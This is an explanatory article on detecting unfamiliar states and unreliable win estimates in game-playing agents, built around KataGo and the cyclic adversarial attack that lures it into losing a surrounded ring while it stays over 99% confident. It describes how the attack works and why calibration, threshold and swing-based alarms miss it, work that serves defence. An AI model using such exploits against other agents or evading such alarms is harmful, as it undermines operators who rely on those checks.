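# Detecting unfamiliar states and value uncertainty in game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

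## What an alarm at decision time has to detect

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by rewarding actions that lead to good results. In games, the agent usually trains by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. The agent learns only from the states it meets in training, and it may meet others later. A state is in-distribution if it was likely under the distribution of training states, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An agent can misjudge an OOD state with high confidence. Several families of methods are designed to warn of such errors at decision time, after the agent receives a state and before it commits to an action.

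Much of the evidence about such failures comes from KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It plays far better than any human in ordinary games, but there is a known way to beat it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

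KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It is built around a neural network with a shared body and several outputs, called heads. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the two heads that matter most for play. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, with high probabilities for moves that are probably good. The value head estimates each player's chance of winning from the position.

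The program can simply play a move from the policy head, which is what "no search" means. Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree, moving at every step to the child position *c* with the highest value of

PUCT(*c*) = V(*c*) + 1.1 · P(*c*) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(*c*))

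V(*c*) is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far below *c*. P(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(*c*) is the number of playouts through it so far, and ΣN is the total over all the alternatives. Suppose values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and 100 playouts have gone by. A move with V = 0.60, P = 0.5 and 80 playouts scores about 0.67. A move with V = 0.55, P = 0.2 and only 9 playouts scores 0.77, so the next playout goes there. When a playout reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages above it. At the end, the program favours the move with the most playouts. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions examined.

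Search can correct errors in the network's initial output, but the same two heads guide the search. A saving move with a policy probability of 0.001 has an exploration bonus of only about 0.07 after 4,096 playouts. If other moves appear clearly winning, the search may never try the saving move.

KataGo generates its training data by playing against itself, searching as it plays. The policy head learns to predict how the search distributed its playouts, and the value head learns to predict who won. The main run that Wu reports produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. The samples contain far fewer results than positions, because all the positions in a game share one winner. The in-distribution positions for KataGo are those that two copies of it tend to bring about. A legal position that neither copy would steer towards can be almost absent from the training data.

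### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first adversary beat KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then gave the victim a hard-coded rule against early passes and trained a new adversary, which learned what is now called the cyclic attack.

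An expert player on the team reviewed a typical game in which the victim played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened with poor moves, and Black was well ahead before move 10. At move 20 White began to build a small group that looked dead by normal standards. Black's stones closed around it and eventually joined into a ring. From move 74 White spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring from the outside. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with simple moves, some of which a player with a few months' experience might find. Black played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

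The main results, all from 2023, were these:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary is a weak player. It ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and an author who was new to the game beat it, so the strength of the opponent's play gives no useful warning. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong Go programs on which the attack works. The team's expert also learned to carry it out by hand and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot.

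Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026) that extra training on cyclic positions has since corrected the vast majority of KataGo's old misjudgements. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, and retrained adversaries have beaten defended versions of KataGo.

### Legal moves and false observations

The cyclic adversary is an adversarial policy, an opponent that wins by taking legal actions that lead the victim into states it misjudges. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents instead used observation perturbations, which change the agent's input but not the true state, for instance by adding noise to a camera image.

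Tampered inputs and positions reached through ordinary play call for different detectors. A tampered input doesn't match the real state of the game, so a detector can look for the mismatch. In the cyclic attack there is no mismatch, because KataGo receives the board exactly as it is. A 2022 experiment by Lan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues discuss, falls between these cases. Lan and colleagues added two chosen moves to a board, which made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. The altered input implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move, which an opponent cannot arrange by playing.

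Outside games, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on a robot's lens, change what the agent observes but not the environment itself. Semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, change how the environment responds to actions. An adversarial policy is closer to a semantic anomaly, though it fits the category imperfectly. The rules of Go stay fixed, but the next position the victim faces depends on the opponent's reply, and this opponent replies in ways that self-play rarely produced.

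### Four possible targets

An alarm in KataGo could be aimed at any of four things:

- **An unfamiliar state:** the position was improbable in self-play.
- **An uncertain outcome:** either player could well win.
- **A wrong value estimate:** the value head's output is far from the truth.
- **A hostile opponent:** the other player is choosing moves to exploit this particular agent.

Several of these occur together in a successful cyclic attack, but a detector of one does not necessarily detect the others. After nine moves of the game described above, White's opening was already strange and White was certainly hostile, yet the victim was right to estimate that it was well ahead. An alarm for unfamiliar states might go off there even though the victim had made no misjudgement. The empty board is the most familiar position in Go, and the result from there is close to a toss-up between equal players,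 so an alarm for uncertain outcomes would go off at the start of every game. After move 189 the ring could no longer escape, but the victim remained confident of winning, so an alarm for the agent's own uncertainty would miss this confident error.

A hostile opponent and an error by the victim can also occur separately. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in six of them the victim broke out of the encirclement before the adversary had any clear chance to capture. An opponent that isn't trying to exploit KataGo could accidentally create a cyclic position that KataGo misreads.

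Whether a value estimate is wrong depends on what it is compared with. At move 9 the victim's estimate was right about the position, because a sound player would go on to win from it, but it was badly wrong as a forecast of that game, because the victim was about to fall into a trap. An error detector trained on the final results of games would therefore classify the estimates early in an attack differently from one trained on the judgement of a stronger analyst.

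### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Go has no dice and no hidden information, so under perfect play every position has a fixed result. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that a 70% estimate in 9×9 Go reflects the program's uncertainty, because a solved position would be a definite win, a definite loss or exactly balanced. But the value head learns from games between imperfect players whose moves are partly random, so some of that uncertainty is real chance in how those games turn out.

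Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard way to separate the parts when several versions of a network are available. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a prediction is:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The disagreement term, formally the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, is the epistemic part. If two networks evaluating the same position both give Black a 50% chance of winning, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. If both give 99% and Black is in fact lost, the total is only 0.08 bits and none of it is epistemic, because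 the formula cannot detect an error that the networks share.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector assigns each state or transition a number, the anomaly score, and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous cases that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. Suppose a detector scores ten Go positions, four from cyclic attacks and six from ordinary games:

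| Kind of position | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.25, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Ordinary | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the alarm catches three of the four attack positions (75%) and goes off wrongly on one of the six ordinary ones (17%). Lowering the threshold to 0.22 catches all four attacks but gives three false alarms. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but catches only two attacks.

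The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten positions form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one attack position and one ordinary position. The attack position scores higher in 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24 ≈ 0.83.

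Li and colleagues used these measures to show how much unfamiliarity and uncertainty can differ in image classifiers. They took photographs from the classifiers' training distribution that contained several objects, so that more than one label was defensible. Scores based on the classifiers' uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a broader test, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. These results are not direct evidence about Go, but a value head's win estimate could similarly fail to distinguish a close game from an unfamiliar one.

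A detector with a high AUROC can also be useless as an alarm. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when anomalies are rare, because precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common the anomalies are. If one position in a thousand came from an attack, the detector above with its threshold at 0.50 would raise about 167 false alarms for each attack position and miss a quarter of the attacks. Even a false positive rate of 1% is high for Go. The sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* last about 300 to 550 moves, half of them the victim's, so an unattacked game of that length would cause one or two false alarms on average.

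Positions in a game are not independent draws either. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag (2026) points out that agents shape their own later observations. A detector can therefore score misleadingly well just by tracking how much time has passed. For example, one that only counted the stones on the board would separate late attack positions from early ordinary ones very well. Mittag guards against this by comparing each score after an anomaly starts with the score at the same timestep in a matching run without one.

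For a player under attack, the timing of the alarm matters as much as its accuracy. In games that the adversary won, Wang and colleagues counted the moves from the victim's last chance of winning to the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves against victims with less search and 8.4 against victims with ten million visits. An alarm that reacts only when the capture is imminent is therefore several moves too late. In the game with the fatal move 189, a useful alarm had to sound by Black's previous turn, although White had begun laying the trap at move 20. The AUROC a test reports will depend on whether it counts the positions in between as attacks or as ordinary play.

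## How reliable the agent's own win estimate is

The alarm that needs the least extra computation in a Go program is one based on the program's own win estimate. KataGo's search produces this estimate every turn, so an operator could set a warning for any turn on which it falls below a threshold or changes sharply, without a second network or extra training. The warning is only as reliable as the estimate, and how well the estimate predicts results differs greatly between self-play, human games and games against an adversary.

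### Calibration, Brier score and log loss

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the usual definition, which for a win estimate becomes

P(win | estimate = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Among all positions with an estimate of 70%, for example, the player should go on to win 70% of the games. Few positions have an estimate of exactly 70%, so researchers sort the estimates into bins and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of games won. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

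ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |win share in bin *b* − average estimate in bin *b*|

n_b is the number of positions in bin *b*, and N is the total number of positions. Suppose a program estimates a 90% chance of winning in 100 positions and wins 84 of them, and estimates a 60% chance in another 100 and wins 62. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.02. Each bin holds half the positions, so the ECE is 0.04.

The Brier score and log loss measure the error of the win estimate at each position separately. If *p* is the estimated probability of a win and *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −ln(*p*) after a win and −ln(1 − *p*) after a loss.

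| Estimate | Result | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | Won | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 90% | Lost | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | Won | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 99% | Lost | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. If the agent estimates a 99.99% chance of winning and then loses, the log loss is 9.2. All these measures require the result of the game. Before play, an operator can calculate them from finished games to judge how far to rely on the estimate, but during play the alarm can use only the estimate.

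### How good calibration can hide a fatal error

In a hypothetical test on 10,000 positions from ordinary games, a program gives 2,000 of them a 99% chance of winning and wins 1,980. Its other estimates are equally accurate, so its ECE is zero. If one of those 1,980 wins were a loss, the win share in the 99% bin would drop to 98.95%, a gap of 0.0005. The bin holds a fifth of all positions, so the ECE would rise to 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. The average Brier score would also rise by about 0.0001, and the average log loss by about 0.0005. On the one misjudged position, the log loss would be 4.6, about 460 times the log loss for a win estimated at 99%.

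Even a perfectly calibrated program can have a systematic blind spot. It can lose 20 of the 2,000 positions it rates at 99%, and all 20 could contain a ring of the kind the cyclic attack exploits. Because calibration depends on which positions are included, an adversary that creates such a ring in every game would then make the program's 99% estimates almost always wrong, even though its reliability diagram for ordinary games is flawless.

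A common way to correct a miscalibrated program is to fit a curve that maps its estimates to observed win rates. If positions rated at 99% were won only 95% of the time, the program would display 95% instead. But positions where 99% was accurate and positions where it was too high would both get the same corrected estimate. A strictly increasing curve also keeps all positions in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC of an alarm based on the estimate.

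### Self-play

In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a 2018 discussion on a Go forum, Spight argued that a Go program's win rates do not correspond to any known rate. On this view, a 60% estimate for White does not mean that White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games from the position. Another participant replied that training aims to make the estimate match exactly that fraction, in games where the program plays both sides.

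The mathematics supports the reply. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, had a value network with outputs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), its training minimized the average squared difference between output and result, which on that scale is four times the Brier score. Suppose the player wins a fraction *q* of the self-play games that pass through a certain kind of position, and the network gives every such position the estimate *p*. The average Brier score is then

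*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Minimizing log loss leads to the same answer.

The argument does not establish which positions the network treats as the same kind. Outside openings, the network rarely encounters the same position twice, so it has to generalize from similar ones. If a rare type of position resembles a common one, the network can give both the estimate that suits the common type with almost no increase in average loss. In the example above, correcting the single error would reduce the average log loss by only 0.0005.

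Measurements of how well win estimates match results are scarce for Go. A participant in Spight's thread described how to make one by taking millions of self-play games from Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, grouping the positions by estimate and phase of the game, and counting the wins in each group. Two years later, Yakago (2020) asked for such figures in *Has anyone done human/bot winrate correlation 'experiments'?*, and the best-informed reply was that none were known, even for programs playing themselves.

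The data are better for chess. Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, scores positions in pawns, and its developers fit a separate formula to convert scores into probabilities. They define an advantage of 1.0 as a 50% chance of winning, based on games Stockfish played against itself with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. They warn in the documentation that the probability depends on the opponent and the time limit.

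Joost VandeVondele introduced the first version of the formula in 2020. According to the note on that change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), the formula fit a few million games rather closely, especially for win rates between 5% and 95%. Confident errors would fall outside that range, where the estimated win rate is below 5% or above 95%.

The fit also goes out of date as the engine changes. In September 2026 Robert Nurnberg refitted the formula to 109 million positions from 2.05 million recent games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an advantage that Stockfish had been displaying as 0.78 pawns became 1.00 after the refit, so the old display had understated advantages for the latest versions of the engine.

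An agent trained by self-play can also be poorly calibrated on positions from its own games. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, a game with hidden information. On about 36,000 positions from the agent's own games, one of its value networks was too optimistic by 0.12 on average. The error averaged 0.28 in the first two turns and only 0.01 after turn seven. The developers then retrained the value head of a late version on actual game results alone, using 1.5 million examples. The agent played about as well as before, but the new head still gave an average value of +0.22 to positions that were provably lost. *PokaiTrainer* attributes this to self-play having visited too few such positions.

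### Human games

A self-play win rate estimates what happens when two copies of the program finish the game. Human players make different mistakes, and weaker players make more of them, so the same advantage is worth less to them. Chess engines allow a direct comparison, because several groups have fitted curves to the same kind of score. Lichess, an online chess site, uses

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* · *c*))

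where *c* is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn, a draw counts as half a win, and *k* = 0.00368. That value comes from games between online players rated about 2300. jk_182's *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* started from about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept only those in which the players' ratings were less than 50 points apart and at least one player was above 2500. Fitting the same formula to these games gave *k* = 0.00755. For Stockfish against itself, a contributor to *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses at an advantage of one pawn.

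| Players | Expected score when one pawn ahead |
|---|---|
| Online players rated about 2300 | 59% |
| Grandmasters | 68% |
| Stockfish against itself | 75% |

Stockfish's scale has shifted between versions, so the gaps are approximate, but the order is as expected. The grandmaster curve also overestimates grandmasters' scores when they were ahead by three pawns or more, so jk_182 replaced it with a flatter one.

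*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, found that humans converted their advantages less often than a chess engine did, even when their ratings were similar. It compared humans rated 1500 to 1520 with an engine set to a rating of 1500 and playing itself, using positions with the same calibrated expected score. To turn a result from engine games into a conservative estimate for humans, the study subtracts 0.08, for example lowering 0.71 to 0.63.

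A separate curve for each level of player would still miss differences between positions. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) selected 1,661 chess openings that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality and analysed 16.1 million occurrences of them on Lichess. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that many openings favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points. To test whether this was noise, Park split the accounts into two groups and used each opening's skew in one group to predict its skew in the other, comparing only positions from the same family of openings. The slope was 0.69, where 0 would mean pure noise and 1 would mean the skew carried over fully, and it rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions. The skew may partly reflect who chooses each opening, but positions with nearly the same engine score still had reliably different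 results.

Similar problems arise in Go, though there is less data on them. A contributor to Spight's thread observes that stronger networks give more extreme estimates for the same lead, because strong players are more likely to keep it. A reply to Yakago mentions that KataGo gave Black about an 87% chance of winning on an empty board without komi, the points White normally receives for moving second. For two beginners, whose mistakes often lose more points than komi is worth, Black's real chance would be much closer to even. The same reply notes that an 85% estimate may represent a half-point lead at move 200 but means something quite different at move 50.

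These errors matter to people who use KataGo to review games, but they are milder than those an adversary can cause. In a human game, the player to whom KataGo gives a 90% chance of winning is still usually ahead.

### Games against the cyclic adversary

Wang and colleagues recorded both players' win estimates during the cyclic attack. In a typical win for the adversary, the victim's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

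They also averaged the victim's log loss over many games at 4,096 visits per move and compared it with the loss in self-play. In games the adversary won, the victim's loss stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and approached it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Some of the early excess isn't misjudgement, because the victim really was ahead at first. The late improvement isn't a warning either, because the game continues after the capture. In one of these games, which lasted 347 moves, the victim lost the ring at move 273, about 25 to 35 moves before the average loss returned to normal.

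A threshold on the win estimate would therefore work poorly as an alarm. An alarm that goes off below 50% would give no warning while the adversary builds the trap, and would often go off only when the ring is about to be captured, several moves after the victim could last have saved it. An alarm for suspiciously high confidence would go off too often, because most one-sided games reach 99% at some point.

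Bots reacted just as late to human attackers. In one game against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot, the position was beyond saving by move 189, but the bot did not resign until move 237. Programs usually resign after their win estimate has been very low for a while, so the resignation may lag a few moves behind the estimate, but a lag of 48 moves is very unlikely.

The adversary's value network, which had trained on games of exactly this kind, gave estimates that changed more slowly and were less confident than the victim's. The board therefore contained the information needed for a better estimate.

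### Sudden swings as an alarm

In some games the victim's estimate did not simply collapse once. *Game analysis*, a page on the attack's website, follows the estimate through the 347-move game:

| Move | Victim's win estimate | Log loss, given that the victim lost |
|---|---|---|
| 248 | 91% | 2.4 |
| 250 | Below 1% | Below 0.01 |
| 254 | Above 99% | Above 4.6 |
| 266 | Below 1% | Below 0.01 |
| 268 | 99% | 4.6 |
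| 272 | Below 1% | Below 0.01 |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. The agent's win estimate swung during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must play elsewhere before recapturing. Each exchange can change which groups survive, so some of the swings may have reflected real changes on the board.

Calibration nevertheless limits how often such reversals should happen. An estimate has to move during a game, and Spight points out that if Black is at 80% at move 200, Black's estimate should fall to zero by the end in a fifth of such games. Suppose every estimate is calibrated given the game so far, and let *f* be the share of positions at 99% from which the estimate later falls to 1% or less. The player loses at least 99% of those games, so these losses make up at least 0.99*f* of all games from positions at 99%. But the player loses only 1% of all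 such games, so *f* is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%.

By the same argument, the fall from 91% to below 1% should happen at most about 9% of the time, and each of the four later reversals at most about 1% of the time. All five in a row should happen at most about once in a billion games. The victim's estimates in this game were clearly not calibrated in this sense, and an alarm could detect that without knowing how the game ended. An alarm set to sound at the second reversal would have done so at move 254, 19 moves before the capture. If the last chance to win came 6.4 moves before the capture, the average in games against victims that used less search, the victim could still have won when the alarm sounded.

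Real engines fall short of this ideal in ordinary play too, so a practical alarm would have to allow for that. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional Go games, reports that the win rates of AlphaZero-type programs fluctuate dramatically when the score is close. One small endgame move can change the winner of a half-point game, and a program that displays only win rates will show a large swing. KataGo also estimates the score, so an alarm could ignore swings when the score estimate has barely moved. The swings in the cyclic game would still trigger the alarm, because a large ring is worth dozens of points.

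Small changes in the win estimate are mostly search noise. One participant in Spight's thread analysed a professional game with Leela Zero and measured how far the human moves fell short of the program's preferred moves. Black's average shortfall was 3.24 percentage points with 1,600 playouts and 0.30 with 102,400. Spight compared two analyses of another game, one with about twice as much search as the other, and found a difference of 3 points or more on 11 of 137 moves.

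Averaging the estimate over several turns is less useful if its errors persist from one move to the next, and Spight's comparison suggests that they do. If the shallower search's errors were independent between moves, the sign of the difference between the two analyses should have changed about 68 times. It changed 50 times, even after Spight subtracted the typical difference. Spight attributes this to features of the board that mislead the program and usually stay there for several moves. A ring can stay there for more than a hundred moves, so the program could be confidently wrong for ten turns in a row, and averaging those estimates would not correct the error.

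The main weakness of a swing alarm is that it goes off only when the win estimate changes sharply. If the estimate stays above 99% until the move before the capture, the only large change comes after the victim can no longer respond. The alarm helps only if the program corrects its estimate, at least briefly, while the ring can still escape.

### Errors without an adversary

KataGo also misjudges positions that nobody designed to exploit it. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can compute the result of perfect play. The puzzles divide the board into small independent areas, and in the 22 original problems White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. KataGo also played matches against the solver from winning positions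 that were mostly easier, and with 500 visits per move it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

Husna and Müller examined two failures in detail. In their problem C.3, White has a single winning move, so the correct estimate for that move was 100%. KataGo's win estimate for every move stayed below 40%, and after 25,600 visits it was spending almost all its search on a losing move. The low estimate may still have been a reasonable forecast of KataGo's own result, since it was about to miss the win. In a modified version of problem C.11, the estimates for losing moves remained high, and KataGo found a winning move but abandoned it as the search grew longer.

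One suggestion is to measure the error separately for winning and losing moves, because similar win rates for both indicate that the program is not evaluating the position correctly. This requires an exact solver to identify which moves win. Without one, an alarm based on similar win rates could not distinguish such a position from one where every move wins, because the estimates would be equally flat in both.

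A chess network that misses a winning move can also underestimate its chance of winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined a chess network on puzzles that have a winning move. The value head gave an average win probability of 63.0% on puzzles where the policy head found the move, and 21.6% where it did not. On the missed puzzles, the value head rated a draw as the most likely result. Because the two heads agreed on these puzzles, an alarm that compared them would have detected few of the failures.

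*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of confident win estimates that are the reverse of the true result. A life-and-death problem asks whether a group of stones can survive. The solver's network is much smaller than KataGo's, was trained on 2.5 million self-play games that began from such problems, and outputs values from −1 to 1. The researchers selected seven of the 83 problems the solver had solved in a classic collection, partly for their unusual patterns, so the study does not measure how common the errors are.

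In one problem Black survives, but after one of the solution's moves the network gave White a value of 0.99. Read as a win probability, this gives White, the losing side, a 99.5% chance, for a log loss of 5.3. One move later the network still gave Black only about a 20% chance. In another problem White survives, but the network gave Black a value of 0.99, which search eventually changed to −0.95.

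Both problems depend on a technique called *ishinoshita*, "under the stones", in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back on the points those stones had occupied. Shih and colleagues suspect that the pattern was too rare in the training data. Results from a much simpler game support that explanation. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compared AlphaZero's values with the true result of every legal position and found the largest errors in positions AlphaZero had seldom or never visited in training.

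## KataGo's predictions of its own error

Besides its policy and value heads, KataGo's network has an output that gives a probability for every possible final score. Other outputs predict the search's conclusions over the next few turns, and two heads predict how far off those predictions will be. These outputs share the body of the network with the value head, so they add almost no computation. The predicted error would help against the cyclic attack if it rose while the win estimate was still above 99%.

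### The score distribution

A finished game gives the value head a single win or loss to learn from, whereas the final score also shows by how much. Wu therefore gave the 2019 network a head that outputs p̂(*x*), the predicted probability that the game ends with a score difference of *x* points. Two loss terms train it:

exact-score loss = −0.02 · ln p̂(*s*)

cumulative loss = 0.02 · Σ (F(*x*) − F̂(*x*))²

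Here *s* is the actual final score, and the sum runs over all possible scores. F̂(*x*) is the predicted probability of a score of *x* or less, and F(*x*) is 0 below *s* and 1 from *s* upwards. Suppose Black wins by 5 points and the head assigned that score a probability of 50%. The first loss is 0.014 however the other 50% was distributed. The second is 0.005 if all of it was on a 6-point win and 0.275 if all of it was on a 60-point win, so training on the second loss moves the remaining probability towards the actual score.

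The spread of the distribution is its standard deviation:

σ = √(Σ (*x* − μ)² · p̂(*x*))

where μ is the predicted average score. KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, the documentation for programs that send positions to KataGo, lists two versions of it. The field rawScoreSelfplayStdev is the network's own figure, and scoreStdev comes from the search, whose mechanics make it significantly too high. In the documentation's sample output, two moves into a game, the search's spread is 24 points and the estimated lead is 8. With nearly the whole game still to play, a wide spread is no sign of a mistake.

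The spread also depends on how KataGo will play from the position. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a discussion of what KataGo's average score means, Wu (posting as lightvector) gave an example in which KataGo is losing and has two options. Move X leads to a stable endgame and a loss of 4 points, give or take one. Move Y complicates the game, so that KataGo occasionally wins but usually loses heavily, and its average result is a 20-point loss. KataGo maximizes its chance of winning, so it plays Y. The score distribution learned from such games is wide and centred on −20, even if the network's evaluation of both moves is exactly right. Wu proposed predicting the lead instead, which is the number of points that would make the game even (4 in this example).

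For a large ring, the score distribution has one advantage over the win estimate, because its standard deviation responds more strongly to a small chance of capture. Suppose the head predicts a 30-point win with a standard deviation of 5, and the capture of the ring would turn this into a 50-point loss. Giving the capture a probability of just 1% would almost double the standard deviation, to 9.4, but lower the win estimate by only about one percentage point. However, the head learns that probability from self-play, which rarely produces such captures.

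A related head predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu added it because the fact that a game was lost doesn't show which region the network misjudged, whereas the ownership errors are concentrated in that region. KataGo can also output how much the predicted ownership of each point varies across the search tree. This could show an operator which stones' fate is uncertain, provided that some of the lines searched include their capture.

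### Short-term forecasts

The next group of outputs forecasts KataGo's own later win estimates. KataGo's documentation of its methods defines the target for a position at turn *t* as an exponentially weighted average:

*z*(*t*) = (1 − λ) · [*v*(*t*) + λ*v*(*t* + 1) + λ²*v*(*t* + 2) + …]

Here *v*(*t*) is the search's value estimate at turn *t* of the self-play game, always from the same player's perspective. A turn is one move by either player. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink, and the average horizon is about 1/(1 − λ) turns.

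On a 19×19 board, KataGo uses three horizons of roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns, and it uses shorter ones on smaller boards. For a horizon of 6 turns, λ is 5/6, so the current turn gets 1/6 of the weight, the first six turns together get about two thirds, and the first twelve get 89%. KataGo also has similar targets for the score.

These targets are less noisy than the result of the game, because a blunder a hundred moves later barely affects them. Wu found that networks trained on them seemed to learn slightly faster, but hasn't fully retested this with recent networks. According to the documentation, the more important benefit is that short-term forecasts make other methods possible, including predicting error.

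### The error heads

KataGo has one error head for the short-term value and one for the short-term score. Both use only the shortest horizon. If *v̂* is the network's current forecast of *z*, the value error head has the target

*e* = (*v̂* − *z*)²

and its own output *ê* is trained to match *e*, with a loss close to (*ê* − *e*)².

For example, suppose the network forecasts a short-term value of 0.70. The search also gives 0.70 on the current turn, but 0.60 on the next and 0.40 on every turn after that. The weighted average *z* is then

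(1/6) · 0.70 + (5/36) · 0.60 + (25/36) · 0.40 ≈ 0.48

so the forecast was off by 0.22 and the target for the error head is about 0.05.

Training treats the forecast *v̂* as a constant when the error head's loss updates the network. Otherwise, training could reduce that loss by making the forecast worse until its error matched the prediction. The loss is a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme cases because it grows quadratically for small differences but only linearly for large ones.

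These heads predict the gap between the network's forecast and the search results of the next few turns. The target does not directly include the position's true value or the game's final result. According to KataGo's *Releases*, users have been able to read the two outputs as rawStWrError and rawStScoreError since version 1.12.0. Another field, rawVarTimeLeft, roughly estimates how long the game will remain undecided. It is small whenever the network's output already points to a clear winner, so it would also be small if the network were confident but wrong.

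### How the search uses predicted error

KataGo introduced these heads to improve its play. An ordinary tree search averages all the evaluations below a move with equal weight. Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, KataGo has given more weight to evaluations with lower predicted error. The exploration formula also uses these weights instead of playout counts, so an uncertain playout counts as less than one playout and a very certain one as more than one. A small constant added to the predicted error limits how much any single playout can count.

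The documentation gives no exact formula for the weight, but a simple one shows the effect. Let the weight be 0.1/(*u* + 0.05), where *u* is the predicted error on the scale of win probability. The weight is then 1 when *u* = 0.05 and 0.25 when *u* = 0.35, and it cannot exceed 2. Suppose the search has evaluated two positions below a move. The first, during a fight, has a value of 0.90 and *u* = 0.35. The second, after the fight has ended, has a value of 0.50 and *u* = 0.05. The plain average of the two values is 0.70, but the weighted average is 0.58, closer to the more reliable value.

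The same arithmetic makes the estimate worse when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose one evaluation is 0.99 with *u* = 0, because the network misjudges a ring, and another is 0.10 with *u* = 0.35, from a line where the capture is already under way. The plain average is about 0.55, but the weighted average is 0.89 because the weighting discounts the one line that showed the danger. Whether this happens in real cyclic positions depends on what the error head outputs there.

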